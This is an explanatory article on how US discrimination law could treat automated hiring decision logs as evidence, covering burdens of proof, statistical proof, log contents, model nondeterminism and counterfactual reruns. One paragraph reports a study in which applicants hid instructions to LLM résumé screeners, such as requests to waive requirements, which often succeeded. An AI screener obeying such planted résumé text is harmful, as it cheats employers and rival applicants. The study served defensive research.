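# Algorithmic Decision Logs as Evidence in Discrimination Cases

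## How discrimination is proved when no one can see how the decision was made

A decision log is the stored record of how an automated system handled one case: the inputs, the model's version and settings, its score or recommendation, and any change a person made afterwards. Some employers, lenders and landlords use such systems to choose among people, and when someone they turn down sues for discrimination, the log can become evidence. A court would weigh it under rules that American judges and legislators developed mainly between 1964 and 1991, for decisions that people made in their heads and seldom wrote down in full.

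Suppose a woman applies for a stockroom job and has the experience the advertisement asked for. Two weeks later, the company emails her to say it has chosen someone else. She suspects that her sex counted against her, and she may find out who got the job. But she does not know who read her application, what they compared it with, or which fact about her decided the outcome. The employer may know, but it is the party she would be suing.

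### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Her claim would come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work. It covers employers with fifteen or more employees and protects five traits: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Its central rule is that an employer may not refuse to hire a person "because of" one of those traits (*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for these cases).

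An employer who breaks that rule commits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Courts also call this intentional discrimination, though the employer need not dislike anyone. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes one employer who favors men because customers prefer them and another who relies on sound figures showing that women leave the workforce more often. Both commit disparate treatment, however good their business reasons.

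Disparate impact is a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and has no adequate justification. No one has to have intended to discriminate. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power company that reserved its best-paid departments for people with a high school diploma or passing scores on mechanical aptitude and IQ tests. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet these requirements, according to the employment law firm Littler. The company said it wanted to make promotion within the firm easier. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains that the Court found the criteria did not advance that goal and had no significant relation to doing the jobs well. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory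 in operation." Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation," according to the opinion, as quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*.

The difference affects both what the stockroom applicant has to prove and whether the applicant can recover damages. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can recover damages for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact alone.

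### The steps of each proof, and who carries the burden

The order of proof for disparate treatment comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis, laid off a Black mechanic named Green in 1964. Green maintained that race lay behind his discharge and the company's hiring, and he joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars on the roads to the plant at the morning shift change. The next summer the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down, citing his part in the protests. The Court used his case to lay down three steps:

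1. The plaintiff makes a prima facie case, the first showing that obliges the employer to answer. In Green's case this meant showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. It has to produce evidence of that reason, but it does not have to convince the court that the reason was the real one.
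3. The plaintiff shows pretext, meaning that the stated reason is not the real reason for the decision. Here she must persuade the court that the employer discriminated against her intentionally.

In a disparate treatment case, the employer carries only the burden of production, which it meets by putting admissible evidence before the court. It does not carry the burden of persuasion, which would require convincing the judge or jury that its version is more likely than not true. A court of appeals had required employers to meet that second burden, fearing that they could otherwise "compose fictitious, but legitimate, reasons," but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). The justices thought plaintiffs already had enough protection because the employer's explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, an employer who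 wants to win will usually try to prove the facts behind it anyway, and the plaintiff has discovery, in which each side can demand documents and data from the other.

In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the scheme. The burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout, and the opening showing is "not onerous" and no harder for plaintiffs from majority groups. Courts still use the three steps, although Justice Clarence Thomas has signaled he would consider eliminating them, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026).

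For disparate impact, Congress wrote the steps into Title VII itself in 1991. The statute's verb is "demonstrates," and it covers both burdens, production and persuasion:

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of a protected trait.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
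3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose the stockroom hires only people who are at least six feet tall, an example the Congressional Research Service uses. The applicant points out that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that workers have to reach the top shelves, and she replies that a step stool would do. She never has to prove what anybody was thinking, and the employer has a heavier burden than the employer in Green's case did, because it has to convince the court that the rule is justified. But the EEOC text bars the business necessity defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, so an employer who adopted the height rule to keep women out cannot defend it by arguing that workers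 have to reach the top shelves.

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, although a 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such claims low priority and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since called the EEOC's historic approach unconstitutional.

### Why courts have to infer

The prima facie case rules out two common and innocent reasons for rejecting an applicant, that she was not qualified and that there was no vacancy. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned from experience that when nothing else explains an employer's decision, an impermissible motive is more likely than not. The employer then states its reason, and the plaintiff tries to show that this was not the real one. For Green, the Court thought the most relevant evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white employees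 who had done something comparably serious to it. Such evidence would make it hard to believe that the company turned him down because of his protest.

A later case shows how much circumstantial evidence can prove and why plaintiffs have to rely on it. Between 1966 and 1974, the Postal Service repeatedly promoted white employees over Louis Aikens, a Black employee. Aikens had a master's degree, while ten of the twelve white employees promoted ahead of him had no education beyond high school. He also presented testimony that the person responsible for the promotions had made derogatory remarks about Black people in general and about him in particular. The Postal Service's witnesses said that he had turned down lateral transfers that would have broadened his experience. The trial judge ruled for the Postal Service, mistakenly believing that Aikens needed direct evidence of intent.

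In *United States Postal Service Board of Governors v. Aikens* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, noting that there will seldom be "eyewitness" testimony about an employer's mental processes. Plaintiffs may prove their cases by circumstantial evidence, as in any other lawsuit. The Court quoted an English judge who in 1885 compared a person's thoughts to his digestion, saying that both are matters of fact, although thoughts are very difficult to prove.

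Disparate impact claims do not require proof of intent, but whether they avoid the difficulty depends on what the rule is for. Kleinberg and colleagues set out two defenses of it. The first is that impact helps catch hidden motives. A court that cannot know a manager's motives asks whether he has a good neutral reason for a rule that hurts women, and grows suspicious if he has none. The second is that practices that keep a subordinated group down without strong justification are objectionable whatever the motive. For someone who accepts only the first defense, the impact test should matter less as evidence of motive improves, but such evidence makes no difference to the second defense.

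### What people can report about their own reasons

A court can ask a manager why a woman was turned down, but the answer may be false. A manager who rejected her because of her sex has every incentive to name some other reason, and even an honest manager may not know the real one.

Kleinberg and colleagues base this second point on psychology experiments. In one set, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders are present. They then asked their subjects, both subtly and bluntly, whether the other people had influenced them. The subjects persistently denied it, though the results showed that they were wrong. In another experiment, a stranger with five pages to copy asked to cut in at a photocopier. When the stranger gave no reason, 60 percent of people agreed, and when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, 94 percent did. People were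 responding to the form of the request without weighing its content, since 93 percent agreed even when the stranger offered the empty reason "because I have to make copies."

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain their own behavior cannot directly observe its cause and mostly offer a plausible theory of what would cause such behavior. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row and favored the pair on the far right by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

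The findings about stockings and photocopies concern small decisions, and a hiring panel with written criteria and a week to deliberate may know its reasons better than a shopper does. Psychologists also dispute how much unconscious attitudes about race or sex show up in behavior. Still, the findings are a problem for the pretext step, which works best when an employer knows the real reason and hides it. A manager who sincerely believes he picked the candidate with more "presence" isn't hiding anything, and cross-examination may only make him more convincing.

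Researchers can test for discrimination by experiment, without relying on employers' own accounts of their decisions. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names drew a call from the employer 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot account for the gap.

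These figures do little, though, to prove any one applicant's case. On these figures, of every hundred résumés with Black-sounding names that drew no call, three or four would have drawn one under a white-sounding name, assuming the switch never lost anyone a call. The other ninety-six or so would have drawn no call under either name. A real Lakisha who hears nothing can't tell which group she is in, and a civil case requires her to show that discrimination was more likely than not. The experimenters could vary the name and keep the rest of the résumé the same, but she applied only once, under her own name, so she has no such comparison to offer.

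### Why group statistics did not prove one man's case

The Supreme Court met the same gap, between a pattern and a person, in a case about a death sentence. McCleskey, a Black man, took part in the armed robbery of a furniture store in Georgia during which a white police officer was shot dead. A jury convicted him of the murder and recommended death. He argued that Georgia imposed the penalty in a racially discriminatory way, and he relied on research by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth covering more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives their raw figures by the race of defendant and victim:

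| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 70% | 22% |
| White | White | 32% | 8% |
| White | Black | 19% | 3% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |

Raw figures can mislead, because the killings in one row may have been worse than those in another. Baldus therefore accounted for 230 nonracial variables that might explain the differences. After controlling for 39 of them, he found that defendants charged with killing white victims were still 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black victims. The defendant's race made much less difference, a factor of 1.1. Baldus also testified that race mattered most in the middle range of cases, between crimes so terrible that everyone would agree on death and crimes for which few would seek it. He put McCleskey's case in that range.

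McCleskey lost by five votes to four. His claim fell under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids only intentional discrimination, so showing a discriminatory impact was not enough. He had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. He had no evidence specific to that case, and the majority held that the study could not substitute for it.

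The majority's reasons were narrower than the result suggests, because it acknowledged that courts accept statistics as proof of intent under Title VII. It gave three reasons for treating this case differently. Employment cases involve fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant variables, according to the extracts in Open Casebook's *Race and Equal Protection*. An employer can also explain a disparity, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia had "no practical opportunity to rebut" the study. Finally, criminal justice depends on discretion, so the majority demanded "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused it.

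Employment plaintiffs still face this problem to some extent. In Green's case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that figures on a company's workforce might help to show pretext, but cautioned in a footnote that they "may not be in and of themselves controlling" for an individual hiring decision, especially when the employer has an otherwise good reason for it.

Incomplete records also hurt McCleskey's case. The trial judge complained that the researchers' questionnaires did not capture every circumstance that made a crime more or less serious, that in many cases nobody could establish whether there had been a penalty trial, and that in some cases the data did not show whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain.

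Better records would not have solved the rest of the problem, because no paperwork from the 1970s could have shown what influenced a particular juror. An automated system can record the inputs, weights and output for every person it scored, and its operator can run it again. If such a system had rejected the stockroom applicant, she would be asking a court to apply the same steps to very different evidence. Which of those steps substitute for evidence that a full record would supply directly, and which require something no record contains?

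## What a complete decision record contains and why it should make proof easier

The stockroom applicant would learn little from a log that held only her name, a date and the word "rejected." What the employer keeps determines how far a record can replace the inferences that courts now draw. A complete record has two parts. The first covers her application, from the file she sent to any change a person made to the result. The second covers the system's design and is the same for every applicant.

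| Layer | What the employer keeps | What a court can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The form and résumé exactly as she sent them | Whether she applied, and what qualifications she claimed |
| Preprocessing | The facts the software extracted, and the code that extracted them | Whether the system scored what she actually wrote |
| Model version and weights | The exact system in use that day | Which rule applied to her, and whether it also applied to her rivals |
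| Prompt and settings | Any written instructions to the model, and any setting that lets chance in | What the employer asked for, and whether the same input could give another result |
| Score | The raw output | How she ranked, and how close she came |
| Threshold | The pass mark and the date someone set it | Why her score led to a rejection |
| Human override | Who changed a result, when, and the reason given | Whether a person or the system made the final decision |
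| Training data | The past cases from which the weights came | Whose history shaped the rule |
| Target outcome | The result the system tries to predict | What the employer meant by a good worker |
| Candidate inputs | Every fact the designers made available, including those the final model ignores | Whether sex, or something close to it, was on offer |

### Why each layer needs the others

The employer needs both the original file and the extracted facts, because software can misread a résumé. Suppose an applicant left one job in March 2021 and started the next in May 2021. If the software read the second date as May 2022, it would record a fourteen-month career gap instead of a two-month one, and only the original résumé would show the mistake.

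The original files of the people who beat her matter too, because a log that kept only their scores would not show whether any of them had cheated by putting instructions to the screening model in a résumé. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb used large language models to screen résumés, some of which contained instructions of this kind, such as a request to waive a requirement. These requests succeeded about 96 percent of the time under the weakest safeguards and less than 6 percent of the time once the researchers clearly separated résumé text from the employer's rules.

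A score is also hard to interpret without the model version and the pass mark. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score out of 100 that best matched the model's own yes-or-no recommendations. The cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so an applicant with a 60 would pass with one model and fail with another. In an audit of models that grade essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that strictness can also shift between versions of a single model. An employer that updated its screener during a hiring round could therefore hold two applicants to different standards without meaning to.

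Overrides need the most careful labeling. Suppose a manager waives a required certificate for a man who doesn't have one. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the assessment of his evidence separately from the authorized exception, so that the record still shows that he lacked the certificate and who waived it. In his case against McDonnell Douglas, Green needed that kind of comparison with someone outside his group whom the employer had treated more leniently.

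### One applicant's log entry

Suppose the company had 2,000 applicants for its stockroom jobs, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and screened them with a formula:

score = 0.30 + 0.04 for each year of experience + 0.05 for a forklift certificate − 0.10 for a career gap of more than six months

Anyone who scores 0.60 or more goes through to an interview. Sex is not an input. Our applicant has seven years of experience, the certificate and a career gap, and her log entry looks like this:

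| Layer | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Input as received | Web form and résumé, stored unchanged |
| Preprocessing | Experience: 7 years. Certificate: yes. Gap over six months: yes |
| Model version and weights | Version 3: base 0.30; year 0.04; certificate 0.05; gap −0.10 |
| Prompt and settings | None; the formula has no prompt and no element of chance |
| Score | 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.53 |
| Threshold | 0.60 |
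| Result | Rejected |
| Human override | None |

This entry gives her most of the information she lacked when the email arrived. A formula scored her and compared her score with a fixed mark, not with the other applicants' scores. She fell 0.07 short after losing 0.10 for the career gap.

The entry doesn't record her sex, so anyone comparing the women's scores with the men's has to get that information from another source. It also doesn't include the reason a career gap lowers the score by 0.10. To find out, she needs the design records or the person who picked the number.

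### The argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in a decision than when only people do. Their argument depends on four premises, each of which can fail.

The paper starts by treating proof as a problem of attribution, of finding what caused a gap. If fewer women than men get through a screen, the employer may have used sex directly, chosen a goal that disadvantages women, collected the wrong facts, or built a rule that predicts badly. Or it may have done none of these, and the groups already differed on average when they applied. In the paper's example, African Americans make up 15 percent of college-age people but 6 percent of students at top private universities. Those figures point to a barrier somewhere, but a plaintiff has to name a defendant, and the barrier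 might lie in the admissions office or in the schools that applicants attended years earlier.

The next premise is that a screening system consists of two algorithms. The screener takes in facts about a person and returns a score, as the stockroom formula does. The trainer is the procedure that produced the screener. A manager could have picked the formula's four numbers by hand, in which case there is no trainer and a court has to ask the manager about them. But the company could also have obtained them by training, which involves these steps:

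1. It assembles records of past workers.
2. It chooses a measure of how well each of them did, the target outcome.
3. It decides which facts about them the procedure may use.
4. It runs the procedure, which looks for the weights that best predict the outcome.
5. It checks the result on workers whose records it held back.

People make the early choices, such as which outcome a system should predict, and those choices strongly affect how it ranks applicants. The paper gives the example of a police department that trains a system on its past officers. If the department chooses arrests as the outcome, the system will favor applicants who are likely to make many arrests and rank those who would be good at building trust with residents lower.

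The paper's third premise, drawn from this, is that the screener follows mechanically from the trainer. Once people have chosen the data, the outcome to predict and the facts the procedure can use, the statistics determine the weights. If left-handed officers performed as well as right-handed ones, the procedure will not use handedness, whatever the designers think of left-handed people. Any discrimination must then have entered through one of those human choices.

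A dishonest designer could depart from the procedure, for example by hiding a line of code that lowers every woman's score. One proposed check is for an outsider with the same data, outcome and inputs to train their own screener. If the outsider's version predicts much better, the company's version was doing something other than predicting. This is a good test for sabotage that reduces accuracy, but it would miss a screener that predicts just as well as the outsider's and rejects more women. The test also depends on the company's screener having been trained on a hiring outcome, and an employer can use a general-purpose language model for hiring without any such training.

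The last premise is that a company can store each component and outsiders can test it. The outcome, the inputs and the training sample are things a company can hand over, whereas even a cooperative manager cannot hand over the process by which she formed an impression. Given the screener, an investigator can run one applicant or a whole population through it and see who passes. Given the trainer, an investigator can feed it invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones, and become suspicious if the resulting screener still strongly prefers white applicants. The authors would also let plaintiffs compare the company's choices with benchmarks:

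- the outcome it chose, against other outcomes for which it had data
- the inputs it collected, against those of similar companies
- its training sample, against all its past applicants and hires

They are careful to add that an unusual choice is suggestive and would not be enough to prove discrimination on its own.

The authors say that one must run an algorithm, not just read it, to know what it will do. The stockroom formula is an exception, since anybody can work it out on paper. With larger systems, the argument depends on being able to run the stored system again and trust the result.

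### Splitting a gap into four parts

The authors back up the attribution premise with a formula. Take an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of applicants, and let x stand for a complete description of a person. A share p(x) of the advantaged group fits that description, and a share q(x) of the disadvantaged group. For any quantity v that depends on x, they define

D(v) = Σₓ [p(x) − q(x)] · v(x)

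which is the average of v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. They then need four functions:

- f(x) is the person's true productivity.
- g(x) is the outcome the designer chose to measure instead.
- h(r(x)) is an estimate that uses only r(x), the limited set of facts the system has about the person.
- t(r(x)) is the score the person actually gets, because the designer has to estimate h from training data and ends up with t.

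The gap in average scores between the two groups is then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

where t∘r just means "apply r, then t."

The first term, D(f), is structural disadvantage, the difference in true average productivity that exists before the employer does anything. Poorer schooling for one group could cause it.

The second is the effect of the choice of outcome. In the authors' example, a data-entry firm could measure how much data each worker enters but measures hours at work. If women spend fewer hours in the office because of duties at home, the firm will see a bigger difference between men and women than their output justifies.

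The third is the effect of the firm's choice of inputs. A firm that records where applicants went to high school, but not how well they did there, cannot identify strong students from weak schools. High schools in the United States are still heavily segregated by race, so this omission can hurt minority applicants in particular.

The fourth is the effect of training. Suppose a hiring manager feels threatened by very capable women and hires only women who interviewed badly. A system trained on the women he hired will underestimate women in general, even if its outcome and inputs are well chosen.

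In an invented example, an employer scores applicants out of 100, and men average 8 points more than women. The gap is 1 point in true productivity, 4 points in the outcome the employer chose, and 6 points in the best estimate the available inputs allow. The four terms are therefore 1, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, and only the first point existed before the employer made any choices.

The equation is always true because D(f), D(g) and D(h∘r) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but the terms still have to be measured, and a complete record supplies only part of what that requires. The record contains everyone's score, so the total is easy to compute once the applicants' sex is known. An expert can estimate the training term by retraining the model on better data. The term for the chosen outcome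 is harder to estimate, because the employer has seen that outcome only for the people it hired. The paper calls this the selective labels problem and says that it has had little systematic study.

No record contains true productivity, because employers can't observe it and use a stand-in instead. In the example above, a court might work out that structural disadvantage and the choice of outcome together account for 4 points but be unable to tell whether the split is 1 and 3 or 3 and 1. That split matters a great deal to a defendant, who chose the outcome but is not responsible for the schools. Settling it takes evidence from outside the log about what counts as good work in the job.

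The formula also uses average scores, but a pass mark determines who gets an interview. If many women score just under 0.60 and many men just over it, a small difference in averages can produce a large difference in interview rates.

### Storage, secrecy and systems that keep changing

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues do not expect these benefits to follow automatically. They want the law to require companies to store all the components of an algorithm, including the training data, and make them available for examination and experiment. Without safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A year later, in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), they wrote that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect "with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems."

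According to Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, companies are likely to object that large data sets are expensive to keep and that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The 2019 paper answers the first objection by pointing to the Dodd-Frank Act, which after the 2008 financial crisis required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Keeping a few thousand job applications is a small burden by comparison. The comparison doesn't address the secrecy objection, which is strongest when an organization buys its system from an outside vendor, because the algorithm is the vendor's product and the vendor has good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

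The paper also limits its claims to systems whose trainer, screener and training data are fixed objects in storage. It excludes systems that learn continuously, such as web search and online advertising, where new data arrive so fast that nobody may have kept a copy of the system as it stood at a given moment. The paper counts hiring among the settings that fit, but a single hiring process can include both kinds of system. The stockroom formula may stay the same all year while the advertising platform that decided who saw the job posting changes by the minute, and a woman who never saw the posting has no log entry to ask for.

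When a person overrides the system, the old difficulty of proving why someone made a decision returns for that case. A good record identifies each override, but the real reason for it may be known only to the person who made it, if to anyone.

### When the same input gives a different answer

All of this testing assumes that a stored system, given a stored input, will reproduce the original result. The stockroom formula will return 0.53 for our applicant every time. A hosted language model, which runs on a provider's computers and which the employer uses over the internet, may return different results for the same input.

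A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request should produce the same answer.

In practice, a language model often doesn't give the same output when it is rerun on the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,230 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,240. A server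 processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. An applicant's result could therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the service at the time.

The lab asked an open model for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds and the lab's took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a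 similar feature in a widely available program for running models.

An employer that runs its own model can replay a decision exactly if it accepts slower speed. It should also record the hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can change a model's responses. This is especially true of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps where an early rounding difference can grow.

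Different wording does not always mean a different decision, however. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced distinct texts in roughly 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had the same model repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and only 2.8 percent of its verdicts at temperature 0 differed from its usual choice. The figure was 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, and between 13 and 14 percent for both models at the default temperature. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, which makes this a harder test than most hiring decisions would be. Even at the default temperature, the verdict never changed on about three in ten questions, but on one question more than half of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

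*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation in token probabilities was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If screening decisions behave the same way, an applicant whom the model clearly favors or clearly rejects will get the same result on replay, but a borderline applicant may not.

An employer also cannot always lower the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models do not accept the setting and return an error if asked directly to change it. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) shows how much difference this can make. The researchers graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of several models. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, gave 65.2 percent of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, did so for 13 percent. In the essay-grading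 audit, however, the cheaper models' scores were highly repeatable at temperature 0, and one model's were perfectly repeatable.

An employer may not know which model it used, because providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). OpenAI offers a "fingerprint" field meant to help customers notice such changes, but not every response includes it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent repeated requests to a hosted model through an outside service, and no response carried a fingerprint. None of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original answer, although they requested the same random choices each time. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. Four calls is a tiny sample, but the contrast fits the other studies.

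In a second experiment, the same researchers saved 24 snapshots of a piece of software partway through its tasks, in an environment where its tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. An expert who reran a rejected application five times and got five rejections could likewise have failed to reproduce the original run. The expert has to compare the replay with the output in the log, so the employer has to store that output as well as the means of reproducing it. The final result of the task was the same in every run,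 even where the steps along the way differed, so a replay can also reach the original decision by steps the system didn't originally take.

Where exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the same application many times and report how often the application fails. Roy and colleagues did this with their résumés, making 20 calls for each one even at temperature 0. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95 percent probability of matching the verdict from 50 runs, and 15 runs for the least stable questions.

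Suppose the system rejects the plaintiff's unchanged application in 60 of 100 runs. The log proves that it rejected her on the day, but chance is part of the explanation, which slightly changes her claim. Chance also makes it harder to test the effect of a fact about her by changing it and running the system again. If a single rerun with a different name or no career gap produces a pass, the change may have caused it, or it may be one of the 40 passes in 100 that occur without any change. The investigator has to measure how much the results vary when nothing changes before drawing conclusions from a difference.

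## Causation and proxies: re-running a decision with one fact changed

Title VII forbids an employer to reject an applicant "because of" her sex, which courts read as a test of causation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, describes the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A court can't re-run a manager's past decision, so it has to infer what the manager would have done. If the employer used an automated system and stored both the system and the application, an expert can change one fact in the application, re-run the system, and see whether the outcome changes.

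### What "because of" requires

A but-for cause is a fact without which the outcome would not have happened. An outcome can have several but-for causes. In the Court's example, a crash happens after one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, and each mistake is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed.

The stockroom applicant scored 0.53 and needed 0.60 for an interview. She would have scored 0.63 without the deduction for her career gap, or 0.61 with nine years of experience instead of seven. Either change would have gotten her an interview, so the gap and the missing two years are both but-for causes of her rejection, and there is no basis in the formula for calling either one the real cause.

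American statutes differ on whether a plaintiff must prove but-for causation. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff alleging age discrimination must prove age was the but-for cause, and that the employer never has to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. SCOTUSblog reports that in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Court unanimously held that a plaintiff alleging race discrimination in contracts, under a separate 1866 statute, carries the same burden throughout the lawsuit. She must therefore plead but-for cause in her complaint, usually before she has seen any log.

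Title VII's standard is easier to meet. Since 1991, a plaintiff has been able to win by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer would have rejected her anyway. If the employer proves that it would have, she can't get damages or an order to hire her, but she can get a declaration that the employer broke the law, an order to stop the discrimination, and lawyers' fees.

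Suppose the stockroom formula also took 0.03 from every woman. A woman with eight years of experience, no certificate and no gap would drop from 0.62 to 0.59 and lose her interview, so her sex would be a but-for cause. Our applicant would drop from 0.53 to 0.50 and fail either way. She could argue that sex was a motivating factor, but the employer could avoid damages by showing that she would have failed without the deduction. If the deduction were for age, she would lose, because *Gross* requires age to be a but-for cause.

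With a human decision-maker, "we would have rejected her anyway" is usually speculation by an interested party.

### Turning a question about the past into an experiment

If a decision system has been stored, an expert can resubmit a real applicant's own application under another name and compare the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment could not provide this comparison because it used fictitious résumés, with names such as Lakisha and Emily.

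A counterfactual re-run, meaning a replay with one input changed, takes some care:

1. Replay the original application and check that the output matches the one in the log.
2. Change the chosen fact everywhere it appears. A new first name is of little use if the email address still contains the old one.
3. Keep everything else as it was that day, including the employer's prompt and the pass mark. If the system ranks applicants against each other, keep the same rivals in the same order.
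4. If the system has an element of chance, run both versions many times.
5. Compare the decisions as well as the scores.

Chance complicates the legal question, because a civil plaintiff must show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Suppose the system rejects the plaintiff's unchanged application in 60 of 100 runs, but in 40 of 100 when the only change is replacing her name with a man's. At least 20 of her 60 rejections, or one in three, would not have happened under the man's name.

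If p is the failure rate with her own name and q is the rate with the man's name, her name caused at least (p − q)/p of her failures. That minimum reaches one half only when q is at most half of p, which here is 30 failures in 100. The true share could be higher, because in some runs the man's name might turn a pass into a failure. So a 20-point gap would be strong evidence that sex was a motivating factor, but would not by itself establish but-for cause in her case.

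### When the protected trait is an input

The simplest case is a system that uses the protected trait itself. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hires online teachers. According to the EEOC, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States because of their age. HR Dive reports that, according to the agency's complaint, one applicant applied with her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

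The applicant did not need to see the code to compare the software's decisions under two birth dates. If she had lacked a qualification the job required, the software might have rejected her under both, and the comparison would not have shown whether her age affected the decision.

If the software worked as the EEOC alleged, sex was also a cause, because the software would have rejected a woman of 57 and accepted a man of 57. The EEOC sued under the age statute, but the rule resembles one in a sex discrimination case, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). The company in that case allegedly refused to hire women with young children while hiring men with young children. It argued that motherhood was the reason, and the Court rejected the defense that sex was only part of the rule.

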